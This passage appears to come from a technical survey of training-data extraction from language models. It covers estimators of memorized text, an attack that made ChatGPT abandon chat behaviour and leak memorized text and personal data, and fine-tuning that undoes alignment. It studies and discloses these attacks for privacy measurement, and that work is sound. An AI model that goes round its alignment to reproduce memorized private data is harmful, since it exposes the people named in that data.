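The simulated discoveries add no evidence beyond the original sample, so any error in the early probabilities carries over into the later ones. For short extrapolations, the result should be close to the Good–Toulmin prediction, but longer ones depend increasingly on the smoothing. The result also depends on where the simulation stops, because new strings keep appearing as long as some have a count of one. Nasr and colleagues describe stopping after 10 million simulated generations, so their result is a forecast for a large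 but finite amount of output.

Andersson (2022), in *Sequential Good-Turing and the Missing Species Problem*, compared this kind of simulation with the Good–Toulmin estimator and its smoothed version on real and simulated data. The simulation did better than the smoothed version in some situations but not all.

Sequential Good–Turing gave the highest total for all nine models, 1.6 to 1.9 times the Chao1 estimate. The other two formulas gave totals only 8 to 13% above Chao1's. Nasr and colleagues conclude that sequential Good–Turing gives the best lower bounds. However, a higher lower bound is better only if the true total is higher still, and a billion tokens are too few to determine whether it is.

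### Five hundred times more output

To test the forecast, Nasr and colleagues generated 500 times as much text from GPT-Neo 6B and found more than 30 million different memorized 50-grams. The true total was therefore at least eight times the 3.56 million that sequential Good–Turing had predicted, though they describe it as nearly ten times. It was at least 13 times the Chao1 estimate.

All four estimates were therefore valid lower bounds but poor predictions of the total. The previous section's theory gives no reason to expect better, because no method can guarantee an accurate prediction when the extrapolation factor is far above log n, where n is the number of memorized 50-grams in the first sample. Extrapolating from one billion tokens to 500 billion is a factor of 499, while n was at most 2.2 million, which has a natural logarithm of 14.6.

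The yield fell as the output grew. The first billion tokens contained 591,475 different strings, and each later billion added about 59,000 on average. Over the whole range, doubling the output increased the number of different strings by about 55%. But Nasr and colleagues describe the growth as still nearly linear after several hundred billion tokens, so 30 million is only a lower bound.

A power law would have overestimated the number of strings instead. Eriksson's formula, with an exponent of 0.785 for GPT-Neo 6B, predicts about 78 million different strings after 500 billion tokens, roughly two and a half times the number found. This is closer than the other estimates, but the formula could be badly wrong for another model, and an overestimate cannot be used as a lower bound.

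The forecasts improved with more data. The Good–Turing estimate converged only after Nasr and colleagues had collected 500 million memorized examples from GPT-Neo 6B. If the memorized share of the output stayed at 0.22%, the whole run contained at most 1.1 billion such examples. The remaining sample to be predicted was therefore at most 1.2 times as large as the one already collected, which is close to the range in which the Good–Toulmin method works whatever the probabilities are. The test supports using these methods to forecast what happens when the sample roughly doubles, but not to estimate a total from a small sample.

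### Why Pythia 1.4B led and then fell behind

Pythia 1.4B led GPT-Neo 6B after a billion tokens but fell behind in longer runs. All four estimates in the table put Pythia 1.4B ahead, so an auditor relying on them would have missed the reversal. The estimates cannot reliably rank models by how much an attacker could extract, though they can still be valid lower bounds, because a lower bound can be much further below the true amount for one model than for another.

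Pythia led early because it produced memorized text more often, not because that text was more varied. About 0.45% of its output was memorized, against 0.22% for GPT-Neo 6B. Nasr and colleagues therefore also plotted the number of different memorized strings against the total number of memorized strings, leaving out output that wasn't memorized. On that plot, GPT-Neo 6B led from the start. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* mentions product descriptions and pieces of code that came up repeatedly.

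The share of strings that had appeared only once also pointed to the reversal. Working backwards as before gives 72% for Pythia 1.4B and 79% for GPT-Neo 6B. With these shares as power-law exponents, GPT-Neo 6B overtakes Pythia 1.4B at about 90 billion tokens. This is close to the 60 billion queries that Nasr and colleagues give for the reversal, but the agreement may be partly luck, since a small change in either exponent would move the crossing point a long way.

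Other comparisons between models need similar caution. Pythia 6.9B has two versions, one trained on data from which the developers had removed duplicate documents. The estimated totals for the two are 6,762,021 and 6,761,831. Each estimate could be several times too low, and by different factors, so removing duplicates could still have made a large difference to the true total.

### What the extrapolation takes for granted

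An estimated total applies only to the prompts that produced the sample. At about four characters per token, 100 megabytes of Wikipedia contain roughly 25 million different five-token blocks. Nasr and colleagues drew hundreds of millions of prompts from this pool, so they must have used most blocks several times. In the formula for the expected number of different strings, p_i is an average over the whole pool. If only one block can lead to a string, the chance that a query returns it is at most about 1 in 25 million. If no block can lead to it, further sampling will not find it.

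The GPT-2 study shows how much the prompt matters. Carlini and colleagues had found 273 examples by prompting the model with short pieces of web text, but they could not reliably reproduce any of them by using the same prompts again. When they supplied all the text that came before the memorized part, nearly all of the examples reappeared.

The estimate also assumes that the model and its decoding settings stay the same across all queries. This was easy to ensure for the nine open models, because the researchers had the weights on their own machines. A company can change the model behind a product at any time, and queries from before and after the change cannot be treated as one sample.

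The assumption that draws are independent is harder to justify. Separate outputs are independent, since each comes from a randomly chosen prompt, but the 50-grams within an output are not. A memorized passage of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 − 50 + 1 = 951 different 50-grams. If the model reproduces the whole passage once, f1 rises by 951 from a single discovery. If it reproduces the passage again, all 951 strings move from f1 to f2 together.

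This overlap does not necessarily bias the estimated total. If every memorized passage is 1,000 tokens long and always comes out whole, each contains 951 overlapping 50-grams, so the number of strings found, f1, f2 and the Chao1 total are all 951 times as large as they would be if passages were counted instead. But a margin of error that treats the 50-grams as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √951, or about 31. If passages vary in length, a few long documents could dominate the result. The published estimates have no margins of error, so readers cannot tell how much chance affected them.

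Changing the order of the strings does not solve the problem. Spangher and colleagues, whose samples also arrived in groups, averaged their curves over 150 random orders, but they point out that this smooths the curves without making the observations independent. It would be better to follow Eriksson's advice on linked items and count the number of outputs in which each string appears. If every occurrence is counted instead, a paragraph repeated within one output has its strings removed from f1 even though only one query returned them, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding something new is then too low.

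Ordinary text causes a similar error. *Forking* (2026) used a Good–Turing estimate from 49.7 million tokens of training text to predict how often a given context would be followed by a continuation not previously seen after it. The prediction was too low for a separate set of text. A comparison of two halves of the training text gave a similar underestimate, so differences between the training text and the separate set could not be the only cause. One likely reason is that unusual phrases often recur within a document, which leaves too few phrases that appear only once.

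Overlap also makes it hard to convert a number of 50-grams into an amount of text. Thirty million different 50-grams could come from a single stretch of about 30 million tokens, or from 30 million separate snippets totaling 1.5 billion tokens. At four characters per token, that is 120 megabytes to 6 gigabytes. Nasr and colleagues estimate that GPT-Neo 6B could reproduce nearly a gigabyte of training data. Since the model can be compressed to a few gigabytes without becoming less useful, they conclude that verbatim training data takes up about 10% of its capacity.

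### Strings found by extraction and by prefixes

A gigabyte is about 0.1% of The Pile. The same model had memorized at least 1% of The Pile according to the prefix test, so even 500 billion tokens of output seem to have recovered only about a tenth of what it had memorized. To see which strings extraction missed, Nasr and colleagues compared their results with a published set of training passages that Carlini and colleagues had put through the prefix test in 2022. The 2022 study used samples because testing every passage in The Pile would have taken more than 30 years on a single graphics processor.

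| | Completed from its prefix | Not completed from its prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted with Wikipedia prompts | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The prefix test had found 5,010 of these strings. The extraction attack recovered 1,799 of them (36%), along with 618 that the prefix test had missed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that verification had been the main obstacle in earlier work, and that simple attacks recover a surprisingly large part of the memorized text. The jump from about 600 strings to 30 million supports this. But after several hundred billion tokens, the attack had still missed nearly two thirds of the prefix test's strings, so better prompts could recover much more.

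The 36% probably overstates what the attack would recover from the training set as a whole. The prefix test succeeded on 30% of the passages in the table, but on at most about 7% of a random sample from The Pile. This suggests the passages in the table come from a sample weighted towards heavily duplicated text, which Nasr and colleagues found easier to obtain by both methods.

The two lists can also serve as the two catches in a mark-and-recapture estimate. The prefix test found 5,010 strings, extraction found 2,417, and 1,799 were on both lists:

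5,010 × 2,417 / 1,799 ≈ 6,730

The two methods together found 5,628 different strings, so by this estimate they missed about 1,100 other memorized strings among the 16,647 passages in the table. The estimate does not cover the rest of the training set, and it is probably too low even for these passages. It assumes that a string found by one method is no more likely than any other memorized string to be found by the other. Duplication breaks this assumption because it makes a string easier to find with both methods. This increases the overlap between the two sets of results, which lowers the estimate.

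A hypothetical case shows roughly how large the error could be. Suppose the passages include 3,600 easy strings and 5,900 hard ones. The prefix test has a 90% chance of finding each easy string and a 30% chance of finding each hard one. For extraction, the chances are 50% and 10%. If the two methods work independently within each group, the prefix test will find 5,010 strings on average, extraction will find 2,390, and 1,797 will be on both lists. These numbers are almost the same as the real ones, but the true total in this case is 9,500.

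The prefix list was incomplete because Carlini and colleagues counted a passage only if the model's most probable continuation matched the text that followed the prefix at that point in the training data. Among passages that occurred 100 times, 15.8% passed this test. The share rose to 32.6% when the researchers counted any output that appeared anywhere in the training set, as in the suffix-array check.

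## ChatGPT and models with secret training data, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the model's outputs appear in it. Carlini and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-2 and relied on web searches and OpenAI's help. Nasr and colleagues wanted to check far more text than anyone could search for by hand, so they built a substitute for the training set.

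### A substitute for the training data

Nasr and colleagues built the substitute, an auxiliary corpus of about 9 terabytes, by merging four public collections that other groups had compiled for training language models and removing duplicate documents. The Pile supplied 400 gigabytes, RefinedWeb 1,080, RedPajama 2,240 and Dolma 5,600. Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest includes Wikipedia, code and scientific papers. The suffix array for the corpus takes up 45 terabytes, so they split it into 32 parts and loaded one at a time. Building the array and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine.

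Text counted as memorized if a run of at least 50 tokens from it also appeared in the corpus. The corpus lacks some of OpenAI's training text, so the counts are too low.

The method probably misses some kinds of copies more often than others. Models are much more likely to output text that appeared many times in training, and Nasr and colleagues note that such text is also likely to be in the corpus at least once. Licensed or private text is less likely to be there, so the method works best for widely copied web pages and worst for some of the most sensitive material.

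The gaps in the corpus also complicate comparisons between models. In a billion tokens from each of two models of the same size, Nasr and colleagues found 1,322,674 different memorized 50-grams for Mistral 7B and 101,585 for Falcon 7B. A closer match between the corpus and Mistral's training data could explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it, because the corpus includes RefinedWeb, which is part of Falcon's training data and should have made Falcon's copies easier to find.

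### How much the corpus misses

Nasr and colleagues repeated the search with random portions of the corpus to see how the count depends on corpus size. With 200 gigabytes, about 2% of the corpus, they found slightly under 20% of the memorized examples. A curve fitted using only a quarter of the corpus predicted the full count almost exactly. They used the same method to predict that doubling the corpus would reveal about 20% more memorized examples. They concluded that the corpus was large enough to give a nearly tight estimate of how much of the output was memorized.

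Their manual check suggests a larger gap. They searched Google for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 on the web, but only 70 in the corpus. By this measure, the true count is more than twice the automatic count. If each doubling of the corpus raised the automatic count by 20%, the corpus would have to grow to over 150 terabytes to close the gap.

One reason for the discrepancy is that the curve assumes any added text would resemble the text already in the corpus, but the source of the text matters as well as the amount. The Pile contained more of ChatGPT's memorized examples than RefinedWeb, which is more than twice as large, and RedPajama added almost nothing that the other three lacked. Another is that the people who searched the web by hand accepted near-verbatim matches, while the automatic check required exact 50-gram matches to cover at least 80% of an output. Some of the extra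 matches may therefore have been in the corpus in a slightly different form.

A later test suggests that small differences of this kind matter a great deal for long passages. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) extracted passages of copyrighted books from three newer models and searched for the longest ones in two collections of web text totaling about 8 trillion tokens. Around 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation. For these passages, exact matching caused many more misses than gaps in the collections did.

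### What $200 extracted from ChatGPT

Unlike the open models, ChatGPT is also aligned. After pre-training it to predict the next token in a large body of text, OpenAI trained it further to behave as a helpful assistant and to decline some requests. An aligned chat model tends to answer a fragment of web text instead of continuing it, so the usual extraction method works badly.

Nasr and colleagues first adapted that method to gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT they tested, and collected 50 million tokens. Only 0.02% of these, or about 10,000 tokens, were memorized, enough for at most 200 separate copies. By this test, ChatGPT looked safer than every other model in the study. The rate was 0.031% for OPT 1.3B, the smallest of the models with secret training data, and 0.852% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that follows instructions but does not hold conversations.

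They then found an attack that made the model stop responding like a chatbot. It raised the rate of memorized output about 150-fold, to roughly 3% of tokens, and yielded over 10,000 different memorized strings for $200. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, exceeded 4,000. The strings also included code, whole poems, paragraphs from novels and a bitcoin address. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) report 27,171 strings for the same $200 in a later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*.

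The researchers also looked for personal data in 15,000 of the outputs. They used text patterns and a language model to pick out possible phone numbers, addresses, names, birthdays, social media accounts and web addresses, then searched the corpus to see which were real. Memorized personal data appeared in 16.9% of the outputs, or about 2,500. The number of people affected may be much smaller, because Nasr and colleagues describe recovering the details of dozens of individuals. Many outputs may have repeated the same details or contained only less revealing items. The 2025 version counts only phone numbers and email addresses, which appeared in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs. Both percentages describe outputs produced under attack, not ordinary conversations.

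### Two very different totals

To estimate how much a larger budget would extract, Nasr and colleagues first used the sequential Good–Turing simulation, which gave a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-grams. They advise against using this figure because the simulation's forecast for GPT-Neo 6B converged only after 500 million memorized examples, and they had well under a thousandth as many from ChatGPT.

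The same method had given a total of 3.56 million for GPT-Neo 6B, which proved at least eight times too low. That total was still more than twice the 1.5 million estimated for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT produced new memorized strings much faster. GPT-Neo 6B's higher total reflects the sizes of the samples more than what the models had memorized. The ChatGPT estimate is a plausible minimum, but it gives little indication of how much higher the true total is.

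Their other estimate assumes that ChatGPT's output of new strings would decline roughly as GPT-Neo 6B's did, which puts the total at hundreds of millions of 50-grams, or about a gigabyte of text. A rough calculation gives a similar number. ChatGPT's rate of 3% is nearly 14 times GPT-Neo 6B's 0.22%. GPT-Neo 6B yielded more than 30 million different 50-grams in 500 billion tokens, and 14 times that is about 400 million.

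The figure of one gigabyte is also consistent with this. Within a continuous passage, each 50-gram after the first adds one new token, or about four bytes, so 250 million 50-grams make about a gigabyte. This is a minimum, because the first 50-gram of each passage adds 50 tokens. If the passages averaged 100 tokens, each would contain 51 different 50-grams, and 250 million 50-grams would come to about two gigabytes.

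*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' summary, reports that the first $200 yielded several megabytes of training data. At that rate, extracting a gigabyte would cost tens of thousands of dollars, even if none of the output were repeated. If extraction followed GPT-Neo 6B's curve, 250 million 50-grams would take more than 200 billion tokens of output. That would cost around half a million dollars at the $0.002 per 1,000 tokens OpenAI charged for the related instruct model.

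There is some evidence for using one model's curve to estimate another's. ChatGPT produced new strings faster than any of the open models, and its curve had barely begun to flatten. The instruct model's curve was similar even though the researchers had prompted it differently, which suggests that the large number of new strings comes from the underlying model and not only from the attack.

But a curve that starts nearly straight could level off at many different totals. Pythia 1.4B also yielded more new strings than GPT-Neo 6B early on, before new ones became rarer. GPT-Neo 6B received random fragments from a pool of about 25 million, whereas the ChatGPT attack used a much narrower set of prompts, the best of which extracted over 100 times as much as the worst. If those prompts could reach only part of the memorized text, the curve would flatten sooner. Nasr and colleagues also suspect that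 OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same data many times, which could make the spread of its memorized strings either more or less even than GPT-Neo 6B's. The estimate is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude, and unlike the Good–Turing figure, it is not a lower bound.

### Counting strings instead of 50-grams

The number of repeats allows another estimate. Nasr and colleagues report that over 93% of the strings from ChatGPT appeared once and 4% appeared twice. For 10,000 strings, f1 is then about 9,300 and f2 about 400, and Chao1 gives

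10,000 + 9,300² / (2 × 400) ≈ 118,000

The result is only illustrative because the percentages are rounded, but it is consistent with the estimate in the paper's introduction that more queries could extract over ten times as much data. The 2025 version gives the same percentages for its 27,171 strings, which would raise the result to about 321,000.

Neither number is comparable with the 1.5 million 50-grams, because a string is a whole memorized run, whatever its length, and a long run contains many overlapping 50-grams. A set of 118,000 strings would contain 1.5 million 50-grams if the strings averaged about 62 tokens, but nearly 18 million if they averaged 200.

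Counting exact strings and counting 50-grams also treat repeats differently. Suppose the model outputs the first 200 tokens of a web page in one answer and the first 180 in another. Counting exact strings would give two strings, each seen once, while counting 50-grams would give 131 seen twice and 20 seen once. Counting strings can therefore make the output look more varied than it is, which raises f1 and the Chao1 total. Four of the 100 longest examples that Nasr and colleagues published in 2025 contain the same text about the actor Harry Carey.

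### Why a prefix test of ChatGPT found so little

A developer who runs a prefix test on a chat model instead of extrapolating can miss text that an attacker could extract. Nasr and colleagues tested the 1,000 longest strings that they had extracted from ChatGPT. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each string and checked whether it produced those tokens. It did so for 3.5% of the strings, although it had already produced all of them under attack. The instruct model completed 75%. Allowing up to about five errors raised the shares to roughly 7.5% and 84%.

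The prefix test of ChatGPT missed more than nine tenths of what the model had memorized among these strings. The instruct model's success also suggests that both models memorized the strings in pre-training, since OpenAI probably trained them differently afterwards. The 75% figure does not apply to memorized text in general, because the researchers chose the longest strings from a successful attack.

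Alignment can change how likely a string is to appear without removing it from the model. In the formula for the unique count, p_i becomes very small for ordinary prompts but not for the attack. A Good–Turing estimate based on ordinary conversations might therefore correctly predict what more of them would reveal, yet greatly underestimate the total an attacker could extract. A larger sample of the same conversations would not necessarily correct this. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* reports that a hundred million people were using ChatGPT each week and that apparently none of them had noticed how much training data it could produce. The researchers recommend testing the base model (the model before alignment) as well as the aligned model and the finished product. Outsiders could not test ChatGPT's base model because OpenAI had not released it.

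Meta has released both the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so they can be compared directly. Liu and colleagues found that the base model's output covered up to 92% of a book by their measure, and that instruction training reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%. Further training on novels by one author raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. These percentages include matches as short as five words, which Cooper rejects as evidence of memorization. The longest passage the base model copied was 2,680 words, which is much stronger evidence.

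### What fine-tuning access adds

OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune some of its models by training them further on the customer's own examples. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that this access can undo much of the effect of alignment. They fine-tuned each model on two sets of 1,000 examples, then collected 1,000 outputs in response to short fragments of Wikipedia. The table gives the share of output tokens that were memorized.

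| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, with one set | After, with the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The fine-tuning experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, for which OpenAI had granted the researchers special access. The models were not simply repeating the fine-tuning examples. With the more effective set of examples, GPT-3.5 produced no 50-token sequence from its fine-tuning data, and GPT-4 produced 94 among 195,382 different sequences.

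The rate for GPT-3.5 increased about 210-fold after fine-tuning, but the starting rate is uncertain because only about three of the 1,000 outputs before fine-tuning contained memorized text. The increase would be more than 800-fold if measured from the 0.02% found in the earlier sample of 50 million tokens. The rate after fine-tuning is more reliable because nearly a quarter of those outputs contained memorized text.

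The high rate does not show how much training data an attacker could extract in total. For GPT-3.5, the share falls only from 16.87% to 16.61% when each repeated sequence is counted only once, so the sample contains almost no repeats. Chao1 would therefore give a very large and unstable estimate. The 2025 version gives no total for ChatGPT and says only that attackers with larger budgets could extract far more.

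Llama 2's base model is public, so it can be used to check how much memorized training data fine-tuning recovers from a chat model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 4.11% of the base version's output tokens were memorized, almost three times the rate for the fine-tuned chat version. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, results from even the fine-tuned versions may understate how much training data the base models would output.

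Fine-tuning also let the researchers target particular documents. They gave GPT-3.5 the opening of a document and tested whether it could produce the next 50 tokens exactly. It succeeded for over 75% of the strings that the earlier attack had extracted and that were not in the fine-tuning data. For excerpts from published books, GPT-3.5 succeeded about 4% of the time and GPT-4 about 6%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those books were in the training data, so the models may have memorized a larger share of the books they were trained on. Filters can also lower these rates. GPT-3.5 stopped after a few tokens when it began to reproduce *New York Times* articles named in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, so the researchers left the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models out of their test on those articles.

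Later work supports the general finding. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their developers' services and extracted book passages of up to about 460 words. Cooper disputes their coverage figures but accepts that the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal text memorized in earlier training. Cooper estimates that fine-tuning GPT-4o cost about $300 and generating the outputs cost about $11,500. The cost of such an attack therefore depends mainly on how much text the attacker generates.

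### Patches and the limits of the evidence

The original attack depended on a weakness specific to ChatGPT. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on Gemini 1.5 Pro, they spent $113 and recovered text from only 23 training documents. The attack also made twelve open models depart from their instructions, but those with reported figures almost never produced memorized text when this happened. Because the attack worked poorly on these models, the results don't show that they had memorized little.

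The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on August 30, 2023, and published it on November 28. When journalists tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused. Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* describes a later extraction from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dropbox reported it to OpenAI in January 2024, and OpenAI then blocked it. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the fault to particular neurons and offers a fix that does not reduce performance on other tasks.

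These measures can stop an attack, but they leave the memorized text in the weights. They also make it hard to choose between the two estimated totals for ChatGPT, 1.5 million 50-grams and hundreds of millions. That would require a much larger sample from the same model with the same attack, which outsiders can no longer collect.

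## Computing each passage's probability instead of waiting for it, 2024 to 2026

An outsider can learn what ChatGPT has memorized only by waiting for it to appear in the output. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, a tester who already has a training passage doesn't need to wait. The model's token probabilities give the exact chance that it will produce the rest of the passage when prompted with the opening. From that, the tester can calculate the chance of extracting the passage within any number of queries.

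The tester feeds the model the whole passage, usually a 50-token prefix followed by a 50-token suffix. In a single pass, the model computes next-token probabilities at every position, given the true text up to that point. Multiplying the probabilities of the 50 true suffix tokens gives the extraction probability, p_z. Cooper and colleagues note that this takes much less time than generating a continuation, which needs a separate step for each token.

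The value of p_z depends on both the model and the decoding rule. Researchers have mostly used top-k sampling with k = 40, which draws each token from the 40 most probable ones after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. If any true token ranks 41st or lower, p_z is exactly zero.

### From a probability to a number of queries

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, turned this into a definition. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent queries with its prefix have a probability of at least p of producing the exact suffix at least once. The chance that all n queries miss is (1 − p_z)^n, so the condition is

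1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p

This is the same as (1 − p_z)^n ≤ 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p_z), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives the number of queries:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

To have a 90% chance of extracting a passage with p_z = 0.162, an attacker needs log 0.1 / log 0.838 = 13.03 queries, which rounds up to 14. A passage with p_z = 0.002 requires 1,151. Both numbers are more than twice the average wait of 1/p_z, which is about 6 queries for the first passage and 500 for the second. An attacker who stopped at the average would succeed only about 65% of the time. For small p_z, the number of queries needed is close to 2.3/p_z for a 90% chance, 3/p_z for 95% and 6.9/p_z for 99.9%.

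Hayes and colleagues deliberately do not recommend a particular n or p. A developer might accept that a model often repeats a stock phrase but not that it has a 10% chance of revealing a phone number. An attacker can often check a number by other means, so one correct answer among many wrong ones may be enough. Hayes and colleagues suggest comparing n with the number of queries an attacker could afford, or with a provider's query limit for each user.

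### What greedy decoding misses

The figure of 0.162 comes from a passage that Hayes and colleagues tested on Pythia 12B. The true token was the most probable one at each of the first 36 positions in the suffix, but only the second most probable at the 37th, so greedy decoding produced a different token there and diverged from the original. Every later true token would have been the most probable if the 37th had been correct. The usual prefix test counts this passage as a failure, although random sampling returns it about once in every six attempts.

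To check the formula, they generated 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages from Pythia 6.9B's training data, and the success rates matched the calculated ones. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain no copy of a passage with a p_z far below 0.001, so this confirms the method only for passages that are easier to extract. There is little reason to doubt it for the others, because outputs are sampled from the same probabilities used to calculate p_z.

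The main experiment used 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B. Random sampling passed that rate after about 3 queries per email if an email counted as extracted at a 10% chance of success, after 17 at 50%, and after 169 at 99.9%. Each of these pairs gives a p_z of about 0.04 in the formula, so all three results follow from about 1.3% of the emails having an extraction probability of 4% or more.

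Greedy decoding therefore understates what someone with hundreds of queries per email could extract and overstates what someone with fewer than ten could count on. It can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B on the same emails, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under random sampling at every query budget.

The extraction rate for Pythia 2.8B cannot exceed 9.04%, however many queries an attacker makes, because the other emails have a p_z of zero under top-40 sampling. This limit is nearly seven times the greedy rate. Some of that 9.04% may not be memorized, because with enough attempts a model can also reproduce predictable text it has never seen. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection outside the training data. With up to 500,000 queries per email, 4.4% of the Enron emails had at least a 90%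 chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the spam emails.

Spam differs from office correspondence, so the comparison is loose. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared more similar texts, older and newer Wikipedia passages, for OLMo 2 32B. They set a minimum p_z that only about 0.1% of the newer passages exceeded. After they subtracted that 0.1%, 2.64% of the training passages still counted as memorized, more than three times the share that greedy decoding had reproduced.

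### The budget curve and its tail

Given p_z for each passage, the expected share of passages recovered with any budget of n queries per passage is the average of 1 − (1 − p_z)^n over the passages. This is the same formula as for the unique count, except that each passage now has its own prompt, so 10,000 passages require 10,000 × n queries in total.

The list includes passages so rare that no practical sample would contain them. Estimators based on repeats, such as Good–Turing and Chao1, use no direct information about these passages. With p_z values, the tester can compute the curve at large query counts directly instead of extrapolating.

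How the curve behaves at large budgets depends on how many passages have a p_z close to zero. Suppose that the density of passages near zero is C·p^(a−1), where C and a are positive constants and a smaller a means more passages with tiny probabilities. For large n, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so the share still unrecovered is about

∫ e^(−np) · C·p^(a−1) dp = C·Γ(a)·n^(−a)

Γ(a), the gamma function, is constant for a given a. The unrecovered share therefore falls only as a power of n, and halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as many queries, which is 4 times as many if a is 0.5 and 1,024 times if a is 0.1. The table shows the unrecovered share when the density is a·p^(a−1) over the whole range from 0 to 1.

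| Queries per passage | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 8.8% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 38% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 24% |

Recent work derives this law for models that make repeated attempts at solving problems, where p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the short derivation above. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves the converse, that a power law in the number of attempts appears only if the density of p follows a power law near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) covers a contrasting case, in which the density near zero shrinks as fast as e^(−c/p^α), with c and α positive, and the share of failures falls faster than any power of n.

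The same mathematics applies to memorized passages, because it depends only on the probabilities. But these papers are about problem solving, and their results do not show what kind of tail memorized text has.

The Enron results suggest a heavy tail. Hayes and colleagues found that the extraction rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of n, so each tenfold increase in budget added about the same number of emails. This corresponds to a density of C/p, the limiting case as a approaches zero. For Pythia 2.8B, the rate rose from 1.3% when counting emails with a p_z of at least 0.04 to 4.4% when counting those with a p_z of at least 0.000005, or about 0.8 percentage points per tenfold increase. At that pace, reaching the ceiling of 9.04% would take nearly a million times as many queries.

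In 2026, Cooper and colleagues measured a curve over a much wider range. They computed p_z for every overlapping 50-token passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. They then calculated how much of the book lay within passages with at least a 95% chance of appearing.

| Queries per passage | Share of the book recovered word for word |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12.3% |
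| 3 × 10^16 | 55.6% |
| 3 × 10^21 | 68.5% |

The last budget corresponds to a p_z of 10^−21, about the highest value they found in a newer book by the same author after removing its quotations from older sources. Below that value, they could not distinguish memorized passages from predictable prose. Each tenfold increase in budget adds about 3.8 percentage points between the first two rows and 2.6 between the last two. Growth slows only a little over 16 orders of magnitude, as it would with a very heavy tail, but these results cover only one book and one model.

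A book of 200,000 tokens contains 4,000 separate 50-token passages, so even 100,000 queries for each would total 400 million, and most of the curve is out of any attacker's reach. The tail still matters for measuring how much of the book is in the weights, because the first row shows less than a fifth of what the test detected.

A slowing curve is also weak evidence that little text remains to be extracted. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the query formula to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They found that gains were less than proportional to the increase in queries, and suggested that a modest query budget recovers most of the text extractable in practice. That may be true of their models, but logarithmic growth is also less than proportional,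 and with logarithmic growth, going from 100 to 10,000 queries yields as many new passages as going from 1 to 100.

### Counting copies with small differences

A measurement based on p_z counts only exact matches, so it misses near-identical copies. Given the opening of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* about careless people, Llama 1 13B, an early model from Meta, produces the exact continuation with probability 0.143. It is slightly more likely (0.148) to produce a version that differs only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop.

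In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a continuation as near-verbatim if five or fewer token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. A passage's near-verbatim probability is the total probability of all such continuations.

Computing this total exactly would take far too long, because one pass through the model gives the probability of only one continuation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are already more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Nearly all of them are nonsense with almost no chance of appearing, but a tester does not know in advance which ones contribute much to the total.

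Sampling avoids the enumeration but needs too many samples. If a passage has a near-verbatim probability of 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one copy. Cooper and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples. The standard error is then about 0.0001, or a tenth of the value. For 10,000 passages, that would mean generating a billion continuations.

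Their solution is a modified beam search, a method that follows several promising continuations at once. At each step, the search extends each of 20 partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and keeps the best 20. After the last step, it keeps all the candidates, each with its exact probability under top-40 sampling. Adding up the probabilities of the candidates within five edits of the original gives a lower bound on the probability of generating a near-verbatim copy, because the search may have dropped other such copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. A faster version also drops any partial continuation that already differs too much to end up within five edits.

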